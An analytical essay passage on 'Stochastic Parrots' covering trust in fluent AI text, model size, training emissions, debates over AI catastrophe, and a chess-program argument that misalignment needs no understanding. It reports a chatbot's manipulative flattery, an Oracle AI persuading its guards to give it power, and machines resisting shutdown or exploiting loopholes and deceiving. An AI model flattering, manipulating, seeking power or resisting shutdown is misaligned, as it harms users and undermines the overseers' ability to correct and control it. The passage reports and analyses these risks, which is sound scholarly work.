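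These conditions favoured the model. The researchers had told it to be persuasive, and participants in the first experiment got only about half of the questions right on their own, so they had little reason to stick to their answers. The instruction also gave the model an aim to pursue, unlike the parrot in the 2021 paper. The results are good evidence that people trust fluent text without knowing whether the model has any understanding or intent, and that evidence holds even if it does.

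People seem to behave similarly when nobody has told the model to mislead them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises a study by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researching products with a search tool based on a language model tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. In a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, people who relied mainly on chatbots were more confident even when they were often wrong. Several considered chatbots more reliable than web search because the answers "sounded reasonable". Bender and her co-authors had predicted something very close to this. *The Decision to Verify* also notes that ignoring good advice can be as harmful as following bad advice, so teaching people to distrust everything a chatbot writes would not solve the problem.

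### The "bright line"

In their conclusion, Bender and colleagues call work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". They ask anyone who wants to build a system that convincingly imitates people to first understand its effects well enough to prevent foreseeable harm. This is milder than a ban, although a bright line normally leaves no room for judgement.

The line between harmless and worrying systems depends on what a system is for and has little to do with how capable it is. A speech recogniser may use a language model to decide between "ice cream" and "I scream". This is fairly harmless, since the model only helps to write down what a person said. A chatbot that claims to have enjoyed somebody's essay is on the other side. By the same reasoning, a powerful program that writes proofs for a computer to check would raise no alarm, but a crude one that poses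 as a person on a dating site would. Bender later gave similar advice about regulation, following her colleague Ryan Calo in recommending that laws cover what people do with a technology, because the techniques behind it keep changing.

The case for a bright line rests on how people react to imitation, so one can accept it and still reject the parrot picture, roughly as Stone and Stojnić do. Amanda Guinzburg had asked ChatGPT which of her essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT called one of the essays it had not retrieved "a stunning piece", and later offered, unprompted, to write the letter to the agent. Stone and Stojnić compare this with slot machines and social media feeds that companies design to keep people hooked. They argue that such gushing would be manipulative even if a future chatbot could judge essays and really did admire hers. The experiments by Jones and colleagues give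 this worry some support, since flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing a participant's mind.

### Does the size of the model matter?

The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Goldberg objected that the paper never answers this question and that none of its concerns is really about size, since a small model can also learn from bad text, produce slurs and mislead its readers. He thought the framing was dangerous because people might conclude that small models are safe. Timnit Gebru replied that the paper counts the amount of data as part of a model's size. Goldberg answered the next day that the paper shows only that a lot of data doesn't ensure variety and quality, not that a lot of data is bad.

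The later evidence on bias supports him. The smallest of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues audited was a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3. It had the largest racial gap, 3 percentage points in favour of Black names. A larger Llama model released a few months later had no significant gap.

Some of the paper's other concerns do grow with size. Bender and colleagues cite research showing that larger models are easier to trick into revealing personal information from their training data. Documentation also costs more as a dataset grows. One rough answer to the question in the subtitle is that a dataset is too big when its builders can't afford to document it. That limit depends on the budget, so it might be higher for Google than for a university. DeNeutoy, a commenter on Goldberg's essay, added that size makes a model harder to understand.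 If a model with 100 parameters could write as well as GPT-3, researchers could probably work out how it did so.

The danger of misplaced trust comes from the quality of a model's writing. In 2021, only large models could write several coherent paragraphs, so the danger did come with size, but it remains when a smaller model learns to write just as well. A company that took the paper as advice to build small models could document all of its data and still release a biased chatbot that people trust too much.

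## Why did the paper put environmental cost first?

Energy use rises most directly when developers build larger models, because more computation takes more electricity. Bender and colleagues write that for models of this scale "the first consideration should be the environmental cost". They partly mean that a team should consider it before training a model, while it can still decide against the model and save the electricity. They also mean that the field should prioritize energy efficiency, which they think it should have done sooner.

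"Stochastic Parrots" takes its environmental figures from earlier research. In the podcast episode *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*, Bender and Hanna (2023) discuss the subject with two researchers who study it. Bender says there that the paper added only a reminder about environmental racism, which means that pollution and climate damage fall hardest on people who are already marginalised.

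### The cost of a larger model against its benefit

The paper never sets out the weighing of costs and benefits in one place, but its parts fit together roughly like this. A larger model is worth building if

$$B_{\text{use}} + B_{\text{research}} > C,$$

where $B_{\text{use}}$ is what people gain from using the model, $B_{\text{research}}$ is what it contributes to building machines that understand language, and $C$ is everything it costs, including harm to people who never use it. If the model is a stochastic parrot, $B_{\text{research}}$ is close to zero. $C$ stays the same, so the model's uses have to justify all of it.

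Bender and colleagues suspect that language models even set research back. They ask whether high test scores have led the field "down the garden path". Researchers who spend a year getting a language model to pass another test can't spend that year on other methods and other languages. The paper cites the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, who argued that for most tasks, people who use language models must either assume a false statistical relationship between words and meanings or give up on explaining the task and treat the model as "just some convenient technology".

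If language models only parrot text, they lose their value for research on understanding but not for practical uses such as captions, which help deaf people whether or not the software understands the words. To show that the harms outweigh these practical benefits too, Bender and colleagues need their other argument, about who is harmed and who benefits. Their examples from the Maldives and Sudan concern people who suffer from climate change and have no comparable models in their own languages. In rich countries, voice assistants benefit people who can afford one and speak a variety of the language it can handle. A project's total benefit can therefore exceed its total harm even if many of the people harmed get no benefit.

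The garden-path argument has held up less well than the argument about fairness. Computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures show that language models took mathematics much further than the paper led readers to expect. But nobody knows what other methods would have achieved with the same money, so the claim that the effort was wasted is hard to settle. That claim also matters only to people who wanted a machine that understands, and many developers wanted a machine that works whether or not it understands.

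### Where the numbers came from

The paper's main figures come from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. The largest is for an architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of designs for a neural network and keeps the best. Google had run such a search to improve the Transformer, the design on which BERT and GPT-3 are also based. Strubell and colleagues did not repeat the search. They estimated its energy use from published training times:

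$$\text{kWh} = 1.58 \times \frac{\text{watts} \times \text{hours}}{1000}.$$

Eight graphics chips and their server, drawing 1,515 watts for 274,120 hours, would use about 656,000 kWh, including a factor of 1.58 for cooling and other overheads at an average data centre. At the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kWh, this would emit 626,155 pounds. "Stochastic Parrots" quotes the figure as 284 tonnes, which is about as much as 57 average people cause in a year.

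The comparison of BERT's training with a trans-American flight refers to one passenger's share of the emissions, though it is easy to misread as the whole plane's. Strubell and colleagues estimated that a BERT training run emitted 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, about three quarters of the 1,984 pounds for one passenger flying between New York and San Francisco. A whole jet's round trip emits around 180 tonnes, more than 270 times as much as the training run.

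Their figure of $150,000 is the price of a gain of 0.1 BLEU, a standard score for machine translation. BLEU compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times b \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the machine's words that also occur in the human version, $p_2$ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. The factor $b$ lowers the score of translations that are too short. The search raised the best English-to-German score from 29.6 to 29.7, a difference few readers would notice.

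The dollar figure and the carbon figure assume different hardware. Strubell and colleagues priced the search on Google's own chips, but Google had not published how much power those chips used, so they calculated the emissions for graphics chips instead. On graphics chips, the search would have cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million.

### Google's recalculation

In April 2021, a month after the parrots paper appeared, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the emissions from Google's internal records. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the designers of the search. Another was Jeff Dean, who had told staff that the parrots paper ignored recent work on efficiency. They found that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, which made the earlier estimate 88 times too high:

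| | Strubell and colleagues assumed | Google had used | Emissions after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tried in the search | The larger Transformer, in large batches | A smaller Transformer, in batches one eighth the size | 284 t → 15.2 t |
| Chips and data centre | Graphics chips, 58% overhead | Google's own chips, 10% overhead | 15.2 t → 3.2 t |

The first correction, a factor of 18.7, accounts for most of the difference. Google's researchers had saved money by testing candidates on a small version of the task and scaling up only the best ones. Patterson and colleagues admit that the original report scattered this information over several subsections. The second correction, a factor of about 5, is hard to blame on a mistake by Strubell and colleagues, who had stated that they were assuming average conditions.

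The same recalculation gives figures for the models that the parrots paper was mainly about. Training GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the mistaken estimate for the search. The paper's most striking figure was therefore too high by a factor of 88, but GPT-3 would have been a better example and would have made the industry look worse. Larger models did not always emit more. GShard has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it uses few of them at a time, and its training emitted only 4.3 tonnes.

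GShard also complicates the argument about who benefits from very large models. It translates 100 languages into English, and Patterson and colleagues report that it beat separate models for each language by an average of 13.5 BLEU points. Languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, gained more than Spanish. Speakers of neglected languages can benefit from such a model, at least when its developers build it for them.

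### Strubell's reply

Emma Strubell, a guest on Bender and Hanna's podcast, answered that the estimate used the information available in 2019 and that Google had not disclosed the rest. Strubell had asked the company to publish its real numbers and was glad to have them. But Strubell argued that an error about one search doesn't show that training large models in general uses little energy.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, traces how the estimate spread. The 284 tonnes equal the lifetime emissions of about five cars, and journalists presented this as a figure for training AI models in general. The original study had also included a model whose training emitted only 26 pounds. Developers have since reported much larger totals of 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3. These totals cover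 whole families of models, but Llama 3's is still 40 times the figure that Google had corrected.

That trend counts against a forecast by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. They expected total training emissions to level off and fall within the decade if developers adopted efficient designs, specialised chips, cloud data centres and cleaner locations. Each of these saves energy, but Strubell objected that when something gets cheaper, people often do so much more of it that total consumption rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

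### Training and use since 2025

Patterson and colleagues had also noted in 2022 that the electricity use of the world's data centres was not growing quickly, but now it is. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, put it at about 415 terawatt-hours for 2024 in *Energy demand from AI*. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 and projects about 950 for 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity. These totals also cover data centres' work running websites, video and company software. Electricity use grew fastest at the sites that focus on AI, by 50 percent in 2025.

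Most of the energy used for AI now goes into running models. In the years before 2022, three fifths of Google's AI energy already went into running models and two fifths into training them, according to Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*. The IEA wrote in its 2026 report, quoted in *The IEA Weighs in*, that the balance has since "shifted decisively from training to inference", which means running trained models. Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that running models might come to take more energy than training them, although all their figures were about training and development.

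A single text request uses very little energy. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app, less energy than a television uses in nine seconds. A year earlier, the median prompt used 33 times as much. The 0.24 watt-hours include cooling and idle machines but not training. Counting only the active AI chips, as many earlier studies did, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. An older estimate of 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request, which newspapers still repeat, goes back to a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company about what such exchanges probably cost.

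The energy used to train GPT-3 would power about 5.4 billion prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each. A service that handles a billion such prompts a day would use that much energy in less than a week.

Short text requests don't explain the growth in electricity use, however. The IEA calculates that if AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 1 percent of data centres' electricity. Agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives a range of several to tens of watt-hours for agents, based on tasks with four to six calls to a model. An agent that works for hours presumably needs far more. Kauf therefore attributes most of the expected growth to new kinds of use, such as agents, in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a presentation for the IEA.

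### One energy bill, three verdicts

Whether energy use seems justified depends heavily on the assumed benefit, as Google's architecture search shows. The corrected estimate of the search's emissions is 3.2 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. If the benefit is a gain of 0.1 BLEU, as in "Stochastic Parrots", the search looks like a poor use of energy and money.

Patterson and colleagues count a different benefit. The new design needs about 25 percent less energy to reach the same translation quality, and Google used it to train Meena, a chatbot from 2020. They estimate that this saved 48.5 tonnes, so the net effect on emissions was

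$$3.2 - 48.5 = -45.3 \text{ tonnes}.$$

On this view, even if the search had emitted 284 tonnes, the savings from six training runs like Meena's would have offset them.

But the saving is real only if Google would have trained Meena anyway, and it is worthwhile only if Meena was worth training. Meena's own training emitted 96.4 tonnes. Someone who accepts the same measurements but sees no use in a chatbot that doesn't understand what it writes will add the earlier 3.2 tonnes and conclude that Google emitted 99.6 tonnes for nothing.

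People still disagree about the benefit in the same way. In November 2026, Gebru discussed AI's environmental toll with the journalist Gil Duran. The summary in Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026) reports her view that AI data centres "aren't really necessary". A mathematician who has just received a proof of a famous conjecture from an AI system might well disagree, even while accepting all the figures on electricity use.

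### The costs that remain if models are useful

A tonne of carbon dioxide from training a language model causes the same warming however capable the model is. More capable models may even increase total emissions, because people find more uses for them. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would still be only about 2 percent of emissions from the world's electricity supply, so the size of these emissions alone can't justify putting environmental harm before every other risk of AI.

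Clean electricity reduces the problem, but the two sides disagree about how much. Bender and colleagues argue that data centres take renewable power away from other uses. Patterson and colleagues reply that the supply isn't fixed, because Google's long-term contracts pay for new wind and solar farms. Sasha Luccioni, the podcast's other guest, accepts that some companies do this but says they more often buy certificates, which don't remove the emissions from the electricity they actually used. The disagreement is about whether a purchase causes someone to build a new plant, which doesn't depend on a model's abilities.

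Data centres can also harm the people who live near them. According to Kauf, American developers are building 21 large AI data centres, and all but two of the sites lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city with 100,000 or more inhabitants. Neighbours may face higher electricity prices if new power plants and grid connections don't keep up with demand, although the IEA stresses that good planning can prevent this. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 can cause as much air pollution as 10,000 return car journeys between Los Angeles and New York.

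Outsiders can't weigh any of this without data, and developers now publish less of it than they used to. Luccioni and colleagues found that direct reporting of energy use or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10 percent of notable new models. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84 percent of the text that passed through it went through models whose developers had disclosed nothing that outsiders could use to estimate energy use or emissions. "Stochastic Parrots" asked researchers to report both, and that request is reasonable whether or not a model can do more than repeat phrases.

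## Why does the paper not discuss capable misaligned systems?

People cause every harm that Bender and colleagues describe. Developers train a model on skewed text, readers believe sentences that nobody is accountable for, and police arrest a man over a mistranslation. The paper's closing list of costs and risks includes carbon emissions, wasted research effort, stereotyping, extremism and wrongful arrest, but not systems that plan or that act towards ends their makers did not want.

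In the passage on deliberate misuse, Bender and colleagues mainly warn that people who don't care about the truth can now get large amounts of plausible text on any topic. Besides the extremist forum, they mention services that write students' term papers and a GPT-3 bot that somebody had "let loose" on Reddit. The bot is the paper's closest example to a system acting on its own, but they treat it as one more way for people to spread text and don't ask what it might have been aiming at.

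Bender and colleagues recommend holding pre-mortems and looking at a system's worst performance as well as its average. This advice could cover capable misaligned systems, since a team holding a pre-mortem could easily imagine that its model had pursued the wrong goal, but the paper never gives an example of this kind.

### Tax advice as "dangerous knowledge"

In one sentence of the paper, a low estimate of models' abilities directly makes a risk look smaller. Bender and colleagues write that users might ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as advice on tax avoidance, which is usually legal. They assume that these users would know the answer is "synthetic and therefore not credible" and would use it only as a clue to what the training data contain, so that they could search the web more precisely for real information.

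If so, the model works like a library index. It can't be more dangerous than the documents it points to, because the user still has to find and read them. This holds only if the answer is worth little by itself. Suppose someone asks for a program that breaks into a hospital's computers. They don't have to trust the answer, because they can run the program and see whether it works. If it does, they don't need an original document, and there may never have been one.

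The sentence also fits badly with the rest of the paper, because it presents users as careful, while the main danger elsewhere is that readers believe synthetic text too easily.

Brown and colleagues had made a similar judgement in the GPT-3 paper. They had been watching online forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud, and since the excitement over GPT-2 in 2019 they had seen few experiments with language models and no successful use. They attributed this partly to unreliability. If a disinformation bot writes nonsense 1 percent of the time, somebody still has to check its posts, which limits how many it can send out. But they added that "significant improvements in reliability could change this". Bender and colleagues based their low estimate on the fact that the text is synthetic, which remains true however reliable a model becomes. The two estimates led to much the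 same conclusion in late 2020, but only Brown and colleagues told readers when to revise it.

### What OpenAI's own researchers left out

The 2020 GPT-3 paper suggests that seeing language models as parrots was not the main reason for the omission. Its authors had a high opinion of language models and had invested a great deal of money in scaling them. Yet their chapter on the model's wider effects covers misuse, bias and energy, almost the same subjects as "Stochastic Parrots", but not misalignment.

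"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that, given openings such as "The detective was a", GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83 percent of 388 occupations. On energy, it reports that training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days (a measure of computing work), compared with tens for GPT-2, but that the trained model could write 100 pages for about 0.4 kWh. The chapter on broader impacts, where these findings appear, has no section on a model with the wrong goals. The closest passage is a remark in the limitations chapter that developers might learn the training objective from people.

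Dario Amodei, who designed and led the GPT-3 project, had also led a well-known 2016 paper on accidents with AI systems. That paper focused on machines that act directly on the world, such as cleaning robots, and described systems that only speak or recommend as having relatively little potential for harm. GPT-3 only produced text, so even for people who worried about misalignment, a language model was not the obvious place to look for it.

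In March 2021, the month "Stochastic Parrots" appeared, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind published *Alignment of Language Agents*, a paper on misaligned language systems. They disputed the idea that a system restricted to text could do little harm. They were concerned that a designer might choose the wrong training data or reward the wrong thing, and that a capable system could then exploit loopholes in its objective, or deceive and manipulate the people it talks to. They cited "Stochastic Parrots" and called their own work complementary to it. They listed the unequal distribution of benefits, misuse and misplaced trust as important problems that they left to others.

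Six months later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) named alignment as one of four problems ready for research. It cited recent large models as a reason for a new research plan and emphasized long-term risks.

The idea was older than either paper. Kenton and colleagues build on 2012 work by Stuart Armstrong and others about an "Oracle AI", a machine at least as intelligent as a human that only answers questions. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that it would still be dangerous, for example because it might persuade its human guards to give it more power. So Bender and her co-authors could have raised the subject in the autumn of 2020, and two people who commented on their draft, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, had just helped to write a summary that raised it. But hardly anybody then expected a paper about language models to discuss it. The date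 therefore largely explains the omission, though it can't explain why Bender and her co-authors kept rejecting the subject after others had taken it up.

### Stuart Russell's "randomized parrots"

The parrot picture offers a simple reason not to discuss capable misaligned systems. If a language model has no intentions and no model of the world, it seems to have no goals and no means of pursuing them, so discussing its goals would make as little sense as discussing a dictionary's. This inference could have guided the authors even if it is invalid, although the paper never states it.

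Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, shows by example that the inference isn't necessary. In 2020 he used almost the same image, "randomized parrots", when writing to Bender and Koller. Yet he is one of the best-known researchers to warn that people could lose control of AI. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* argued that a capable machine with a fixed objective will pursue it even where it conflicts with something people forgot to mention, and will have a reason to stop them from switching it off.

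A phrase in an email is weak evidence of Russell's overall view of language models. But even if he rated them as low as Bender did, he still worried about other machines, including ones nobody had built yet. His example therefore counts against dismissing misalignment in general on the grounds that language models are parrots. It counts less against the idea that this view of language models kept misalignment out of the 2021 paper, because that paper is about language models, and Russell might well have left misalignment out of it too.

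### The pause letter

The authors had to take a position on the wider question two years later. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and wrote that research had shown the profound risks of systems with "human-competitive intelligence". The footnote to the claim about research cites "Stochastic Parrots" first, then Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and, further down, Russell's book.

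"Stochastic Parrots" shouldn't be on the letter's list, where it comes first only because the order is alphabetical. None of the harms it describes depends on human-competitive intelligence, and it denies that language models have any understanding. Bender objected at once on Twitter, and Fortune (2023) reported her complaint that the letter fed the hype about AI. She wrote that the risks and harms "have never been about 'too powerful AI'".

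On 31 March the four listed authors replied jointly in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. They objected to "fearmongering and AI hype" about the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds".

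They called digital minds "imagined", which is a claim about capability. If no such minds exist and none are on the way, there is nothing to control. Their other main objection was that harm follows from "the acts of people and corporations", and that talk of digital minds shifts the blame from the builders to the machine.

That concern would be just as reasonable if the machines were powerful, but it doesn't require anyone to stop discussing a machine's goals. When a dog bites a visitor, people can say that the dog was guarding its food and still hold its owner liable. A company that releases a system with the wrong goals is responsible in much the same way, and an account of those goals may help prove the company's negligence.

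The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who did not co-write the parrots paper, also declined to sign the letter because of its claims about capability. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, she objected to its "breathless hype", including the statement that current systems were becoming human-competitive at general tasks. But she agreed with its call to make AI systems more accurate, transparent and "aligned".

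### Whose harm comes first

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors, gave a reason for putting present harms first. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said that the letter asserted priorities that benefit the institute's supporters, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Her reason has little to do with capability, since someone could accept every forecast of powerful AI and still agree that the people a system already harms should get more attention.

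The 2021 paper already shows this priority, which its authors later restated in a public quarrel. Bender and colleagues repeatedly ask who is harmed by a model and who benefits from it. They recommend research that "centers the people who stand to be adversely affected", and they usually specify who those people are, such as residents of the Maldives, LGBTQ writers or a Palestinian man. A machine that escaped everyone's control would threaten people in general, so researchers looking for the groups who are worst off are unlikely to identify that risk.

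The authors also distrust the movement behind the warnings. In their statement, they describe the Future of Life Institute as longtermist, meaning it belongs to a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the distant future. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reports that critics trace longtermism's roots to the eugenics movement. In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued at length that the wish to build AGI comes from a group of ideologies descended from twentieth-century eugenics, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

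The history of an idea can't settle whether a particular machine would obey its users, so this part of the argument is only a reason for suspicion. Gebru and Torres make a stronger argument when they point out that engineers test a bridge or a translation program against the job it is supposed to do. Engineers can't do this for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems for specific tasks. This safety argument becomes more pressing if the systems are powerful, and a researcher who worries about misalignment could accept it as it stands.

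Bender also suspects that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. In May 2023 more than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bender replied, in Goudarzi (2023), that such people cry "Look a monster!" to distract from what their companies are doing. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, summarises a similar argument from Bender's book with Alex Hanna. Bender and Hanna regard stories of doom as a clever form of hype, because such stories present AI as extraordinarily powerful and its builders as the people who can save humanity.

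That may be true of some executives. It doesn't fit Russell, who has spent his career at a university and had such a low opinion of language models that he called them parrots. It also doesn't explain why many researchers outside the companies share the worry.

### Do doubts about capability and doubts about risk go together?

Surveys can show whether the combination of views in "Stochastic Parrots" is typical. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 active researchers in language processing, collected before ChatGPT's release. About half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Fifty-seven percent saw recent progress as a significant step towards AGI, and 36 percent found it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an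 all-out nuclear war.

The answers about capability were related to each other. Michael and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two questions put people in exactly the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between "models could understand language" and "recent progress is moving us towards AGI" was 0.42. People who believed models could understand language were also less likely to think that the field focused too much on scale (−0.35), and people who thought the field focused too much on scale were more likely to call the carbon footprint of large models a major concern (0.38). "Stochastic Parrots" combines doubts about understanding, dislike of scaling and concern about carbon, which also tended to go together among the respondents.

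Belief in catastrophe is not part of this package, nor is it clearly part of the opposite one. Michael and colleagues list the twenty strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, and the catastrophe question is in none of them. The weakest on the list is 0.28, so the link between understanding and catastrophe can't be stronger than that. Squaring the number gives the share of the variation in one set of ranks that the other accounts for:

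$$0.28^2 \approx 0.08.$$

Researchers' views on whether models could understand language therefore account for at most about 8 percent of the differences in how plausible they found a catastrophe. But belief in progress towards AGI was somewhat correlated with fear of catastrophe.

Two clusters of opinion in the survey data combine views from different familiar camps. In one, people who think the field is moving towards AGI also worry about carbon emissions and about systems that are easy to misuse. In the other, people who think much of the field's research is dubious are more likely to find a catastrophe plausible. The second combination makes sense if they imagine someone putting a bad system in charge of something important. The system wouldn't have to be capable to cause a catastrophe that way, and the survey question didn't specify a capable one. Each cluster explains at most about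 6 percent of the variation, so they show only that such combinations are fairly common.

The survey also complicates Mitchell's remark about privilege. An AI catastrophe seemed plausible to 53 percent of respondents who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority and to 46 percent of women. Michael and colleagues suggest that the harm AI already does to these groups may make them more pessimistic about future systems. If so, concern about present harms can lead to concern about catastrophe instead of competing with it.

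A later survey seems at first to show a much tighter link between capability and risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average answers, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement:

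| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn our AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

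The safety researchers expect more from current methods and worry more. But very few of them answered; all their averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven. Most came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the research, and people who choose this career presumably believe in the danger already. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

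The whole sample is more informative. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while only 27 percent agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. Even if everyone in the smaller group also belonged to the larger one, this leaves

$$77\% - 27\% = 50\%.$$

So at least half the respondents wanted researchers to be concerned without agreeing that existing methods lead to AGI. Being "concerned" is a mild demand, and the figure includes people who were neutral about AGI, but Russell's combination of views still looks ordinary. One respondent thought the top misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe "are talking exclusively about LLMs" (large language models).

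The beliefs that went together in Field's data were about what kind of thing AI is. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that anybody can switch off a misbehaving system. The opinion about existing methods was not among the most closely connected beliefs. This distinction matters here because "Stochastic Parrots" makes claims about intent as well as skill. Someone who thinks a system has no intentions may keep seeing it as a tool even as it gets better at difficult work.

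Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research on alignment, since those who had never heard its technical terms worried less. But worrying could also lead people to read more about the subject. In any case, ignorance is a poor explanation for Bender and her co-authors, who received comments from Brundage and Clark and have argued with alignment researchers for years.

### How much each explanation carries

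The 2021 paper does not discuss capable misaligned systems mainly because of when it was written. A paper on the risks of language models written in the autumn of 2020 would probably have left out misalignment even if its authors had believed in scaling, since OpenAI's own researchers had left it out of their chapter on risks a few months earlier. The authors' view of what language models can do visibly affects only the sentence about dangerous knowledge. Their values explain more, because those values determined which harms they looked for and why they looked for them among people with little power.

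After 2021, Bender and her co-authors still dismissed the subject of misaligned language models, although they knew that researchers had by then written about it in detail. The paper's date can't explain this later dismissal, but their view of what the models can do explains much of it. In Scientific American in 2023, Bender and Hanna called powerful machines going rogue a "fantasy". They also complained that nobody could check OpenAI's claim that its models solve problems not found in their training data, because the company kept the data secret. In May 2026 Bender was still speaking of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

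The charge of "fantasy" has held up poorly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 could not have been in anyone's training data, and Lean's community certified it without relying on Anthropic's word. If the critics set misalignment aside only because they doubted the systems' capability, such results should change their minds. Mitchell's point about people who suffer harm now would still stand, as would the argument that companies must answer for what they build. Someone who holds these views could accept that powerful systems exist and still want to spend the next research grant on discrimination or pollution, but would need a reason other than "fantasy" for leaving misalignment off the list.

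## Can a system without understanding still be dangerously misaligned?

"Stochastic Parrots" claims that language models lack communicative intent and a model of the world. Some readers conclude that misaligned AI isn't a real danger, because they assume that nothing can pursue ends without these. The paper doesn't make that assumption or draw that conclusion.

The writer Dan Kagan-Kans, quoted in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, complained in late 2025 that because of the parrot metaphor, much of the intellectual left considers questions about AI's present and future capabilities "settled". Kempt and Lavie worry that people guided by the metaphor may underestimate language models, which would leave them more vulnerable to the risks and less likely to demand regulation.

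### What a chess program needs to win

A chess program means nothing by its moves. When it attacks the opponent's king, it isn't telling anybody anything. A traditional program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on for a fixed number of moves. It gives each position at the end of these lines a score and then works backwards. If $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, the value of a position $s$ is

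$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \max_m V(s_m) & \text{if the program is to move,} \\ \min_m V(s_m) & \text{if the opponent is to move.} \end{cases}$$

The program plays the move with the highest value. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a machine built around this kind of search, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

Three things that people often call "intent" come apart here:

| | What it is | Does a chess program have it? | Does a dangerous misaligned system need it? |
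|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative intent | Wanting to get something across to someone | No | No |
| Conscious purpose | Experiencing an aim as one's own | Presumably not | No |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Adjusting actions to circumstances so that they keep bringing about a certain result | Yes | Yes |

A chess program's opponent can test for goal-directed behaviour by getting in its way. If she defends the piece it is attacking, it attacks something else. A landslide can kill people, but it doesn't change course to get past a wall. A goal-directed system with the wrong goal is harder to contain than most faulty machines because it responds to obstacles by trying another route.

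A programmer can easily give a chess program the wrong goal. Suppose they count captured pieces in its score but forget to reward checkmate. The program will then pass up a checkmate to take a queen. Searching deeper makes it better at capturing pieces but doesn't lead it to end the game. The program is misaligned in the sense that matters here, because it effectively pursues an end its programmer didn't want, without understanding anything.

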